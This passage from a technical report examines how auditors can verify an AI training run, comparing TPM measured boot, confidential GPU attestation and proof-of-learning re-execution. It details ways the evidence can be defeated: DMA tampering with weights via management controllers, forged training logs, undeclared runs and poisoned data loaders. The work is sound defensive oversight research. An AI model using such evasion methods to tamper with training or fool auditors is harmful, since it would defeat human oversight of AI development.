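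A controller has considerable power over the host. It can apply firmware updates and change start-up settings, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. The company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in one widely used controller firmware and worked with its supplier on fixes.

Cybersecurity News reports that in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a controller flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in real attacks. It was reportedly the first such flaw in the catalogue.

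Some changes made through a controller alter the host's measurements. If an intruder uses the controller to turn off Secure Boot on server 17, PCR 7 will have a different value after the next boot. A change to a running server's memory is harder to detect because no new boot measurement follows.

NVIDIA recommends putting controllers on an isolated network, updating them promptly and watching for changes in their firmware and settings. These measures work best against outside intruders, since an insider may have legitimate access to the management network. Separate evidence from the controller would be more useful to an auditor. TianoCore's *Looking Forward* describes controllers with their own TPM and measured boot, including registers for the controller's bootloader, configuration and operating system. The auditor could then request two quotes from server 17, one from the host's TPM and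 one from the controller's. Many existing servers probably can't provide the controller's quote.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

Devices such as GPUs and network cards use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write a computer's memory without involving its CPU. In October 2026, Eclypsium, a company that sells hardware and firmware security, reported that it had used DMA to alter an AI model on an NVIDIA platform. Garland writes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), on the company's site, that NVIDIA worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration.

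A CNN story on Scripps News reports that researchers remotely changed a model's weights and greatly increased the probability it assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second result, the model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The user would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

For this attack, the attacker generally needs to be on a network with access to a DPU or a management controller, and certain security settings have to be off. An attacker with access to the DPU can then change code and data in the machine's memory. Eclypsium says the problem isn't specific to NVIDIA. According to the CNN story, flaws in management controllers, which the security researcher HD Moore disclosed in the summer of 2026, also offer a way into such systems.

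NVIDIA told CNN that it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that the effect of these protections depends on how people configure and use them. These positions are compatible, since both companies accept that the attack needs some of the protections to be off.

CNN also asked two outside specialists to review the findings, and both considered them credible. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, said the attacks were essentially the same as other DMA attacks. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology called the route "a pretty general attack path on modern infrastructure" and said solutions have to start much deeper in the system.

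Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject, so the reviewers' support matters. They confirmed that the attack is plausible, but did not show that many data centres meet its conditions.

### From a running model to a training run

The demonstration involved a model already answering questions. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change at runtime could make a model recommend insecure code. Neither example involves training, so run R needs a separate argument.

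Training servers offer much the same means of access, since they have management controllers and often DPUs. Their memory holds weights, code and data. A direct write to that memory opens no file and starts no program, so it would add nothing to the IMA log or the boot registers.

Altering weights during training could also have longer-lasting effects than altering a running model, which a company can repair by reloading the weights from a clean file. If somebody alters the weights during run R, the job saves the altered weights in its next checkpoint, hashes them and extends the digest into the TPM. The evidence is consistent, and the change may remain in every later copy of X. The claim about checkpoint origin is still true because run R produced the file, but the claim about computation is false.

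Precise control probably carries over less well to training. Unlike inference, training changes the weights at every step, so later steps could weaken or remove the alteration. Crude damage might also raise the loss, the error measure that developers watch during training, and lead them to return to an earlier checkpoint.

The threat also depends on the adversary. An intruder or insider might want to poison X without the developer's knowledge, whereas an operator who wants a false record can simply change the training code or train X somewhere else. The Eclypsium demonstration is fairly good evidence that an intruder could disturb a training run without changing the host's measurements, but weak evidence that they could steer the run towards a chosen result.

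### What a quote can show about DMA protection

The usual protection against unwanted memory access is an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory addresses each device can reach. Intel's *Using IOMMU for DMA Protection in UEFI Firmware* explains that this limit has to be enforced outside the device, because a malicious device may ignore an instruction to stop using DMA.

Measured boot can reveal some of the relevant settings. On NVIDIA's sample Dell machine, PCR 7 recorded that the firmware's DMA protection was off. Linux then applies its own settings, which an administrator can change on the kernel command line. According to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*, GRUB logs that command line and measures it into PCR 8. If server 17 booted with an option that turned the IOMMU off, its boot log would contain that option.

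Suppose the auditor finds that DMA protection was off on server 17 throughout run R. A compromised network card could have changed the weights, but the quote can't show whether one did. Such tampering would have been less likely with the protection on, but the registers would still be the same for an honest run and for one in which somebody bypassed it.

In GPU clusters, GPUs and network cards often exchange data directly, and some of this traffic may bypass the IOMMU. The developer should therefore document how the servers control this traffic, and the auditor should test that control before the run.

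### Code and data on the accelerator

Once the driver has copied code and data to an A100, neither the TPM nor IMA measures them. The threat model in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) includes attackers who change a model's parameters in GPU memory after an initial check. An insider who controls the host's driver is well placed to do this.

*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes University of Toronto research in which changing one bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. A collapse of that size during run R would be easy to notice. Changes with smaller effects are a greater concern for the record, because nobody may have a reason to look for them.

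Because the A100s have no confidential mode, the main defence for run R is to repeat part of the training and compare the result with the recorded checkpoint. This check isn't conclusive either. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers have shown how a dishonest trainer could construct logs that pass it with less computation than honest training requires.

### Physical access to the TPM

The auditor has to trust the connections between a discrete TPM and the rest of the motherboard. The Trusted Computing Group requires the TPM to reset whenever the host does, and at no other time, but lets the manufacturer decide how to attach the TPM to the board. An intact server should follow the reset rule, but the owner of server 17 can open the case and alter the connections.

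Lacko and Švenda cite research in which people with physical access defeated both discrete and firmware TPMs, and they consider TPMs integrated with the CPU much harder to reach. A successful attacker could produce a signed record of a start-up that never happened. This would defeat the claim about boot state and weaken every claim that depends on it. An attacker who extracted the TPM's keys would also defeat the claim about machine identity.

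Replacing the TPMs in all 64 servers with integrated ones is hardly practical, so the remaining defences are seals, cameras and inspections. The TPM's reset counter may also help, because resetting the TPM alone should raise `resetCount`. The auditor can compare the counter with an independent record of when the server restarted.

Physical attacks need time and skill for each server. An operator would rarely choose them while it is easier to train on undeclared machines.

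### Reference values chosen by the operator

An accurate measurement can still mislead the auditor if the developer or an insider has added a modified kernel's digest to the list of accepted values.

Gedela and Yaswanth record each computer's reference values when it enrols, which is another case of trust on first use. In *PDRIMA*, a trusted third party creates and signs the list of reference values when it builds the software. Each entry also includes the oldest acceptable version, which prevents someone from rolling back to an older release with known flaws.

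The manufacturer is the natural third party for firmware. The Trusted Computing Group has replaced its 2021 specification, *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Integrity Measurement*, with requirements for certificates and signed lists of reference values, but such lists don't cover the training code.

### Machines and runs that the record omits

If the developer trained X on undeclared servers, better measurement on server 17 can't reveal it. Leaving those servers out of the declaration invalidates the claims about accelerator identity and completeness.

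Hidden work on the declared servers is slightly easier to detect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a program that reads a GPU's activity counters once a second and distinguishes training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. This could expose a second run on GPUs that the developer reported as idle. But the defence requires knowing that the GPUs exist and having a protected way to read their counters, because software with enough privilege can forge the values.

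### Three changes to run R

Changing the data order, editing a configuration value or replacing a checkpoint may leave a trace, depending on where and when someone makes the change.

| Change | A version that leaves a trace | A version that leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| Data order | Someone edits the data loader's file before the job starts | Someone overrides the random seed with a command-line argument |
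| Configuration value | Someone edits C before the job hashes it | Someone changes the value in memory after the job reads C |
| Checkpoint | Someone replaces the file after the job has recorded its digest | Someone replaces the weights in memory before the job hashes them |

#### Changed data order

The order of the data affects X because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. The manifest of D contains the files' digests, which are the same whatever order the job uses. If the IMA policy covers D, the log records the order in which the job first opened the files, but not the order of examples within a file or in later passes through the data.

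The job can fill this gap by adding a digest of the ordered list of examples to each checkpoint statement. The auditor could then repeat the steps between two checkpoints with the same examples in the same order. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes more detailed evidence, with a quick fingerprint of the training state at every step. It also aims to prove that a run did not use particular data, which a list from the job can't do alone.

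#### Edited configuration value

Suppose C sets a learning rate of 0.0003, but X trained at 0.0006. The timing of the edit determines what the auditor can find:

1. If someone edits C before the job hashes it, the start statement contains the edited file's digest. That digest won't match the original C that the developer shows to the auditor.
2. If someone edits C after the job hashes it but before the job reads the settings, the recorded digest belongs to the original file and the job uses the new value. The job can prevent this by reading the file once and hashing the same copy it uses.
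3. If someone changes the value in memory afterwards, or overrides it with a command-line argument, the file and its digest stay correct.

The job could record the current learning rate with each checkpoint. This would catch an accidental override and some changes by an insider, but an operator who controls the recording code could still make it record 0.0003 when the actual rate is different.

#### Replaced checkpoint

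An intruder can replace a stored checkpoint undetected unless somebody checks the file against the recorded digest before using it. This check matters most after a crash, when the job loads an old checkpoint and continues from it. If the job doesn't check the file's hash while loading it, the intruder's weights enter the run and influence every later checkpoint. Protected processors don't remove the need for this check, since NVIDIA says its confidential containers don't cover the security of storage outside the protected area.

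An insider can avoid a mismatch by replacing the weights in memory before the job hashes them, and the operator can avoid one by having the declared servers record a checkpoint from an undeclared run. In both cases, the auditor would have to repeat the training from the previous checkpoint to discover that it doesn't produce the recorded one.

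## How does this evidence compare with confidential GPU attestation, claim by claim?

Against an operator who wants a false record, a confidential GPU setup can support six of the eight claims, while TPM evidence supports none. Most of the difference comes from the confidential setup keeping the host's administrators out of the job's memory while it runs. But the auditor has to approve the software inside the protected area beforehand, and the evidence can fail if someone physically attacks the hardware.

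Run R can't use confidential GPU attestation because its A100s have no confidential mode. For comparison, suppose the developer repeats the run on 64 servers with eight B200s each and turns confidential mode on.

### How a confidential GPU produces its evidence

The evidence comes from the CPU as well as the GPU. On server 17, the process has six steps:

1. The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine for the training job and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. NVIDIA requires a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD's equivalent, SEV. For AMD, it recommends the newer SEV-SNP, which also protects the memory against tampering.
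2. The GPU restarts in confidential mode. It loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and closes most of its memory and control registers to the host.
3. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine agrees on secret keys with the GPU in an SPDM session.
4. A verifier sends the GPU a fresh number. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with NVIDIA's reference values.
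5. The CPU supplies a separate signed quote that describes the virtual machine.
6. If both pass, the user marks the GPU as ready, and the driver starts accepting work.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in an ordinary memory area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. Each message has an authentication tag, and both ends keep a counter, so the GPU rejects any message that has been altered or sent twice.

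Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested how well an H100 blocks access from the host by scanning its whole 16 MB register area. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned data, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. They couldn't tell whether those 1,042 locations matter, because NVIDIA doesn't document most of its registers.

The CPU's quote resembles a TPM quote. With Intel TDX, it has one register for the virtual machine's initial firmware and four more that software can extend like PCRs. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, users can add their own measurements to one of the four, RTMR[3]. The recording protocol for run R would therefore stay almost the same, except that the job would extend its start and checkpoint statements into RTMR[3] instead of a PCR.

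Even in confidential mode, the GPU's report doesn't cover the driver's kernel module. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes tests of an H100 with a TDX virtual machine on Google Cloud and warns that a modified driver could interfere with the key agreement in step 3. CENSUS therefore wants the driver verified on the CPU side, with IMA or dm-verity (a Linux feature that checks a read-only disk block by block). So confidential hardware still needs some of the methods for A100 servers.

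The fact that a GPU accepts work also doesn't prove that anyone verified it. NVIDIA lets users mark a GPU as ready manually, and CENSUS notes that the attestation report doesn't include the ready state. The auditor needs the evidence itself or a signed result from a trusted verifier.

Intel's attestation service can combine the CPU and GPU results in one signed token. For each GPU, the sample token lists the model, a device number, the driver and firmware versions, whether debugging is off, and whether the measurements matched. It has no entry for the training program, the data or the number of steps. One request covers up to eight GPUs, so attesting 512 GPUs takes 64 requests.

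### Limits for a training run

On Hopper, eight GPUs can share a virtual machine only in Protected PCIe mode, which leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100's memory is unencrypted too, and Blackwell adds encryption for both. Up to eight B200 GPUs can share a virtual machine.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at Confidential.ai, measured the performance overhead of confidential computing in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They trained two models on a single server with eight B200s, with confidential computing on and off.

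| Model | Number format | Time, mode off | Time, mode on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters | 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters | 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | Not stated | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the slowdown entirely to encrypting the traffic between GPUs, since the computation itself ran at normal speed.

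The repeat of run R needs 64 servers, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. Network cards can normally read GPU memory directly (GPUDirect RDMA), but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted path between a CPU and a GPU ran at about 10 GB/s.

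Their figures allow a rough estimate for the 41-billion-parameter model. At every step, the servers average their gradients, the corrections to the weights. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 82 GB, or about 10 GB on each of a server's eight GPUs. With a common averaging method, each GPU sends about twice its share. Sending 20 GB at 10 GB/s takes two seconds, which would lengthen a 15.8-second step by up to 13%. Some of the transfer could run during computation, which would reduce the delay, but encrypting the data for the network might increase it.

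A newer standard, TDISP, lets a confidential virtual machine give a GPU or network card direct access to its memory. This could make the detour unnecessary, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid used did not support it yet.

Google Cloud also documents a fault that can make an untampered GPU fail attestation with a mismatch in one measurement record. The only workaround is to stop the virtual machine and start it again, so a training job would have to resume from its last checkpoint.

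### The eight claims side by side

Each cell in the table lists the adversaries against whom the claim holds, followed by the main assumption. Each of the first three columns includes the evidence in the columns to its left. The device attestation column describes B200s with confidential mode off, because A100s have no documented way to supply the reports. The last column assumes Intel TDX, no physical attacks, and a virtual machine image that the auditor has approved and that hashes its inputs and checkpoints.

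| Claim | Measured boot | With IMA and job digests | With device attestation | Confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine identity | Intruder, insider: the auditor knows which TPM is in which server | Intruder, insider: same assumption | Intruder, insider: same assumption | Intruder, insider: the auditor knows which CPU is in which server |
| Boot state | Intruder, insider: the reference values come from an independent source | Intruder, insider: same assumption | Intruder, insider: same assumption, now also for device firmware | All three: the CPU maker's keys and isolation are sound |
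| Host code | None | Intruder: nobody alters memory or the running kernel | Intruder: same assumption | All three: the image has no exploitable flaw, and nobody can log in to it |
| Declared inputs | None | Intruder: the job hashes what it actually reads | Intruder: same assumption | All three: the program hashes every input and accepts no others |
| Accelerator identity | None | None | Intruder, insider: the GPUs whose keys the auditor recorded on site did the work | All three: the program uses only GPUs that pass attestation |
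| Computation performed | None | Intruder: nobody alters memory on the host or the GPU | Intruder: same assumption | All three: the host can't usefully interfere with commands to the GPU |
| Checkpoint origin | None | Intruder: the job hashes the weights it has in memory | Intruder: same assumption | All three: only the approved program can record a checkpoint |
| Completeness of the record | None | Intruder: the auditor holds the earlier quotes | Intruder: same assumption | Intruder, insider: every earlier stage has a record too |

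Several of these cells are open to dispute, especially in the last column.

### An administrator who can alter memory

The two kinds of evidence differ most on host code. An insider with root access to an A100 server can change the learning rate in the training program's memory without leaving a trace, but on a B200 server in confidential mode, an insider with root access to the host sees only encrypted memory.

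The CPU also keeps untrusted devices out of the virtual machine's private memory, so a compromised network card couldn't rewrite weights there, as it might on an unprotected server. NVIDIA blocks the management controller from reaching a customer's data through the GPU.

This protection works against the host's administrators but not against the virtual machine's. Gu and colleagues point out that compromising the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. If the developer's staff can log in to the virtual machine as root, they can change the learning rate as easily as on an A100 server, and the start-up measurements will still match. The entries for "all three" are therefore correct only if the approved image has no remote login or debugger, runs from a read-only disk and takes all its settings from hashed files.

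That would seriously restrict a large training run. Researchers often inspect a running job, fix a bug and restart, and each fix would need a new image and a new approval. This may well deter developers more than a 10 to 13% slowdown. NVIDIA's bare-metal version avoids the restriction but requires trusting the tenant's own administrators.

### Trust in the CPU's maker

Evidence of the virtual machine's boot state can withstand tampering by the operator because the quote doesn't depend on a TPM whose connections the operator can alter. But the auditor has to trust the CPU's maker more. CENSUS found that Intel can derive the private key behind a processor's attestation certificates, so Intel could sign a false quote that passes every check. CENSUS considers this unlikely, and Intel has no obvious reason to help with a false record of run R.

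Outsiders also can't check all the software underneath. Intel's TDX module isolates the virtual machines, but CENSUS found no way to rebuild it and compare its digest with the one in the quote. Google lets customers verify its virtual firmware but doesn't publish the source code.

The evidence also depends on the CPU. For AMD CPUs on Google Cloud, the hardware-signed report covers the hardware and firmware environment. Evidence about the bootloader and kernel comes from a virtual TPM that Google manages, so an auditor would have to trust Google for that part.

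### How far the evidence reaches into the GPU

No report in either setup contains a trace of the training itself. The auditor infers that the training took place from three claims: approved code ran, the GPU was genuine, and nobody could interfere. In confidential mode, hardware evidence supports all three, but the connection between the driver and the GPU has some weaknesses.

Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves some of the surrounding data unencrypted, including the pointers that mark the next command to read. An attacker on the host could change these pointers to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA and said it might partly undermine the integrity of execution, but they did not show that it could change the result of a training run. They also couldn't fully examine how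 programs start on the GPU, because that software is closed-source.

The entry for "all three" is therefore more convincing for large changes than for subtle ones. Confidential mode can't prevent the operator from stopping the run after 60% of the steps, since the operator can always cut the power, but the last checkpoint statement will contain the real step number.

Confidential GPU attestation gives stronger evidence of accelerator identity. The GPU and the virtual machine share session keys, which solves much of the binding problem. If the approved program sends work only to GPUs that have passed attestation, an operator can't divert half of the work to undeclared GPUs unnoticed.

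The verifier still has to link the CPU's evidence to the GPU's. Intel's combined attestation service didn't work on Google Cloud when CENSUS tested it, so the testers put a digest of the server's certificate in the CPU quote and fetched the GPU evidence over a connection that used the same certificate. That ties both results to one virtual machine, but it doesn't show which building the machine is in. The auditor needs an inventory or a visit to establish that, as with a TPM.

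### Questions that neither setup can answer

Neither setup shows whether the declared data were lawful or complete. The digest of dataset D is the same whether the developer licensed the files or pirated them. A confidential virtual machine gives better evidence that the job used D, but a regulator who wants to know whether D contains personal data has to examine D. If another model generated the files, the record would not include that model's training data.

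Approved code can also be harmful. Suppose the data loader contains an obscure rule that adds a hidden instruction to one example in 10,000. If the auditor approved the loader without noticing the rule, the loader's digest will match the reference value on both the A100 and B200 servers. NVIDIA similarly warns that, with its confidential containers, the hardware can ensure that verified software runs but can't remove vulnerabilities from that software.

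Neither setup can rule out undeclared training runs. The developer could try 20 configurations on a rented cluster, then repeat the best one on the declared servers and publish only that record. Confidential mode may even make it harder to detect from outside whether a supposedly idle GPU is training, because NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in this mode and limits the management controller to anonymous health data.

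### The case for collecting weaker evidence

One reason to use TPM evidence is that it works on hardware developers already own. The 64 A100 servers have TPMs, but nobody can add a confidential mode to their GPUs. For run R, the realistic alternative is an ordinary log that the developer can edit afterwards.

Little published argument appears to address TPM-only training records. CENSUS offers some indirect support for them by calling for IMA or a similar check even with confidential GPUs. This suggests that a developer who learns to measure the A100 servers now could reuse much of that work after an upgrade.

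TPM evidence also catches honest mistakes. If a failed update leaves server 17 with an old data loader that doesn't remove copyrighted text, its IMA log will differ from those of the other 63 servers. If a technician resumes the run from the wrong checkpoint after a crash, the digest in the new start statement won't match that of the last recorded checkpoint. Intruders who install programs or alter the bootloader leave similar traces, which most developers would want to find even without an audit.

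Against a dishonest operator, the benefit is smaller. Faking run R with checkpoints from another building takes planning, and more staff would probably have to know. But the main expense is the second cluster, and a developer who already has one can do the rest cheaply. TPM evidence is better at stopping the developer from changing its account later.

### The case that weaker evidence misleads

The main objection is that customers and regulators may read a valid signature as proof of training. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a similar risk with a different product. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published a standard for releasing encrypted model weights only to approved hardware. The standard's public test suite can report 91 passed checks, but it uses synthetic evidence and skips cryptographic GPU verification. Someone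 who sees only the 91 passes could easily think the suite had tested real hardware.

The article also warns that a valid signature looks the same whether it came from the authorized hardware or from an attacker who extracted the key. This applies to confidential GPUs as well as TPMs.

Suppose the developer in the running example trains X elsewhere and copies the checkpoints to the A100 servers. A summary that reads "64 of 64 servers verified" would still be accurate. If a regulator cancelled an inspection because of it, the record would have done more harm than an unsigned log, which would probably have left the regulator suspicious.

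The more often a false claim would come with an equally valid record, the less a valid record should change someone's mind.

| Statement | Belief before seeing the record | Chance of a valid record if the statement is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intruder changed the servers' software | 90% | 95% | 10% | 99% |
| The developer really trained X in run R | 80% | 95% | 90% | 81% |

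The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For the statement about the developer:

0.80 × 0.95 ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

The chance of a valid record is 95% when the statement is true, because honest servers sometimes trigger false alarms. The chance is still 90% when the developer is dishonest, because an operator can prepare nearly everything the auditor will check. With these numbers, a customer worried about intruders learns a lot from the record, but a regulator who suspects the developer learns almost nothing. The objection is therefore strongest when the regulator treats the 99% as an answer to the question about the developer.

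People can misread confidential GPU evidence in the same way. Intel's token for several GPUs includes one overall true-or-false result. The developer could attach 64 such results to a record even if nobody had approved the code in the virtual machines. NVIDIA tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself". A regulator who saw only the 64 results would learn that 512 GPUs had passed NVIDIA's checks, but nothing about how the developer produced X.

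## What other checks can make up for the missing evidence?

An auditor can repeat randomly chosen parts of run R and compare the results with the recorded checkpoints. This check is the best available support for the claims about computation and checkpoint origin, and it works with A100s because it needs no signed evidence from the GPUs. It can't reveal a second cluster or an undeclared run, so the completeness claim depends on evidence from outside the servers, such as power records, purchase records and inspections.

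### Re-running part of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced the method so that the owner of a stolen model could prove that the owner, rather than the thief, had trained it. The trainer logs the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and examples used in each step. A verifier loads one logged checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next one and compares the resulting weights with those in the log.

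Assume that run R takes six weeks and saves a checkpoint every hour, which divides it into about 1,000 segments. One check then works as follows:

1. The developer commits to the inputs and checkpoints as in the recording protocol and, before training starts, also to the order of the examples.
2. After the commitment, the auditor picks a segment at random.
3. The developer hands over the checkpoints at both ends of the segment, with the optimizer's state and the data. The auditor checks their digests against the record.
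4. The auditor repeats the segment's steps on other machines and measures how far the result is from the recorded checkpoint.
5. If the difference is within an agreed tolerance, the segment passes.

For step 4, *SciCheck* uses a relative error:

error = (distance between the re-run's final weights and the recorded ones) ÷ (distance the weights moved during the re-run)

A model with a single weight might start the segment at 2.00. If the recorded final weight is 2.50 and the re-run ends at 2.51, the error is 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.02. If the developer skipped the segment and recorded 2.00 again, the error is 0.51 ÷ 0.51 = 1.

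The segments also have to form a chain. In run R's record, each checkpoint ends one segment and starts the next, so the sequence leads from the starting weights to X. *SciCheck* doesn't yet require this, and warns that a trainer could commit to segments of one run and submit the model from another. For the start of the chain, Jia and colleagues require a separate proof if the weights came from earlier training, and a statistical test if they are supposedly random. In run R, that test would expose a month of unrecorded earlier training if the developer presented the resulting weights as random.

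### How many segments to check

Suppose the developer falsified a fraction f of the segments. Each independent draw misses them with probability 1 − f, so the chance that at least one of k draws hits a falsified segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With 10% of the segments falsified and ten draws, the chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With 29 draws it reaches 95%.

| Falsified share of run R | Chance of a hit with 10 draws | Independent draws for a 95% chance |
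|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99.4% | 6 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 299 |
| 0.1% (one segment) | 1.0% | 2,995 |

In practice, the auditor wouldn't draw the same segment twice, so finding a single falsified segment with 95% probability would take 950 checks, almost the whole run. Sampling can therefore detect a developer who skipped much of the training with only a few checks, but it is a poor way to find one hour of poisoned training. The auditor can improve the odds somewhat by always checking the last segment and any segment in which the weights changed unusually much.

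Re-running 29 segments would take about 29 hours on 64 similar servers and use roughly 3% of the original computation. On eight servers it would take about ten days, if the model fits on them.

The formula assumes that the developer can't predict the draws. *SciCheck* points out that if the auditor plans ten checks and announces them as training proceeds, the developer knows after the tenth that it can safely fake the rest of the run. The auditor could wait until the end of the run to announce the checks, but then the developer would have to keep every checkpoint. A thousand checkpoints of 980 GB, the size in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, take up almost a petabyte. A better rule is for the auditor to make a separate random draw for each segment, with a 2.9% chance of a check, as soon as the developer has committed to that segment. This gives 29 checks on average and about a 95%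 chance of catching 100 falsified segments, and the developer can delete the segments that the auditor didn't pick.

### Logs that pass without honest training

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model. Later researchers found forgeries that take less work, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two kinds. A trainer can choose starting weights that look random but lie close to the finished model, or add faint noise to the training examples so that each step moves the weights in a chosen direction. Re-running a log forged in either way reproduces the recorded checkpoints, because the trainer did carry out the recorded steps.

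The operator's motive in run R is also different. Jia and colleagues considered a forger who wants to save computation, whereas an operator who wants to hide copyrighted data might be willing to use more. Choi and colleagues therefore set the stricter goal that nobody should be able to find a second dataset that appears to lead to the same model.

Their main defence is to make the starting weights and the order of the examples depend on the data. The trainer hashes every example, combines the hashes with an extra number, and uses the result as the random seed. Changing one character in one example changes the whole order. The trainer doesn't know the order until the dataset is final, so it can't tailor an example to a particular moment in training. In their scheme, the trainer picks the extra number, but for run R the auditor's job number could replace it, which would stop the developer from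 trying many seeds.

A second defence relies on memorization. Choi and colleagues found that a model's error on recent training examples is temporarily lower than on comparable text it hasn't seen. The verifier can test for this at every checkpoint with 1% of the data, using 1.3% as much compute as training. They simulated a forger who joined two GPT-2 runs by switching from one to the other after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed none of the usual memorization of the data from before it.

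Undeclared data is harder to find. The memorization test can't detect it because the verifier doesn't have the extra examples. Re-running the affected segment did reveal the additions the researchers tried, including 5% extra program code in a single segment. But they acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would escape detection, so their method can't yet catch copyright violations or backdoors. A public benchmark's test questions, a tiny part of a large dataset, could probably go undetected in run R in the same way. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

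### Why an honest re-run gives different weights

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding.

If a repeated training run produces a model with a different hash, the mismatch "proves nothing", according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026). Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that types of GPU differ in the number and size of their computing units, so they split and order the same large sum differently across thousands of parallel threads. With the same software, seed and deterministic settings, the researchers got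 identical models on GPUs of one type but different models on GPUs of different types. Deterministic settings also slow training, so large runs often do without them, and then even the same machines can give different results.

An auditor has two ways to deal with this.

Srivastava and colleagues remove most of the numerical differences between GPUs by training at higher precision than the model needs and rounding after each layer. Two GPUs can still round a value in different directions if it lies very close to a rounding boundary, so the trainer logs its rounding direction in these cases and the auditor copies it. This gave exact replication across three types of NVIDIA GPU for two small models. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long, and the logs for GPT-2 took up about 20 MB per step. They haven't yet adapted the method to training distributed across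 many servers, which run R requires.

The auditor can **accept small differences** by measuring how much honest re-runs differ and setting the tolerance a little higher. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ten types of GPU, including the A100 and AMD's MI300X. It compares gradients instead of weights because later processing can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. It also compares the whole distribution of differences because a single average could hide a change to a few values.

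A tolerance leaves some room for cheating. To test how much, Su and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the limits and made the largest change that would still pass. In their tests, none of these attacks changed the model's behaviour as intended, whereas some attacks passed the original proof-of-learning check. The researchers did not consider attacks on the optimizer's state.

The tolerance also has to suit the run. When Su and colleagues reused a tolerance from one dataset on another, up to 1.1% of honest segments failed. At that rate, an honest developer would have about a 27% chance of failing at least one of 29 checks. The auditor should therefore calibrate the tolerance on run R's own data and repeat a failed segment on a different machine before accusing the developer.

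### How well spot-checks have worked in tests

*SciCheck* combines re-execution with a statistical test so that scientists can verify each other's work. One scientist publishes a complete specification of a training run, then trains the model and records statistics about the gradients at each step. A second scientist trains a reference model under the same specification and uses that run to build a detector. The second scientist then uses the detector to look for unusual statistics in the first scientist's run, and also re-runs ten segments of 50 steps each.

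The designers tested this on 2,700 training runs of three types of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters each. The combined check had F1 scores of 0.906 to 0.976. F1 falls with both missed cheating and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The check rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. It caught every run with reversed gradients or corrupted training data, because those attacks affected every segment.

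Fabricated runs were harder to detect. When 10% of the training had been skipped, 31 to 49% of the runs passed the spot-check, depending on the network, while the sampling formula predicts at most 35%. With 30% skipped, 2 to 4% passed, and with half skipped, none did. In one case, the spot-check sampled a partly fabricated segment, but the segment passed because its first 35 steps were genuine, which kept its error at 0.58, within the tolerance of 0.65.

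The statistical detector added little. It couldn't distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones, because the cheat had copied the statistics from genuine training. The spot-check alone did as well as the two checks combined on two of the networks and slightly better on the third. The detector also needs a reference run, which is the main reason verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again. The spot-check took less than 1.5 seconds. An auditor of run R should therefore use only the spot-check, since a reference run would take another six weeks on a comparable cluster.

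These results support the sampling formula, but they don't show how the method performs on a large language model or against a forger who designs the log to pass. Su and colleagues ran tests that are closer to practice. They fine-tuned models with up to 4 billion parameters, and their checks added 14.3% to the computation.

### Who repeats the training

Anyone who repeats a training segment needs suitable GPUs and access to the developer's data and weights. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep these secret, which a developer may not accept. Other designs make different trust assumptions.

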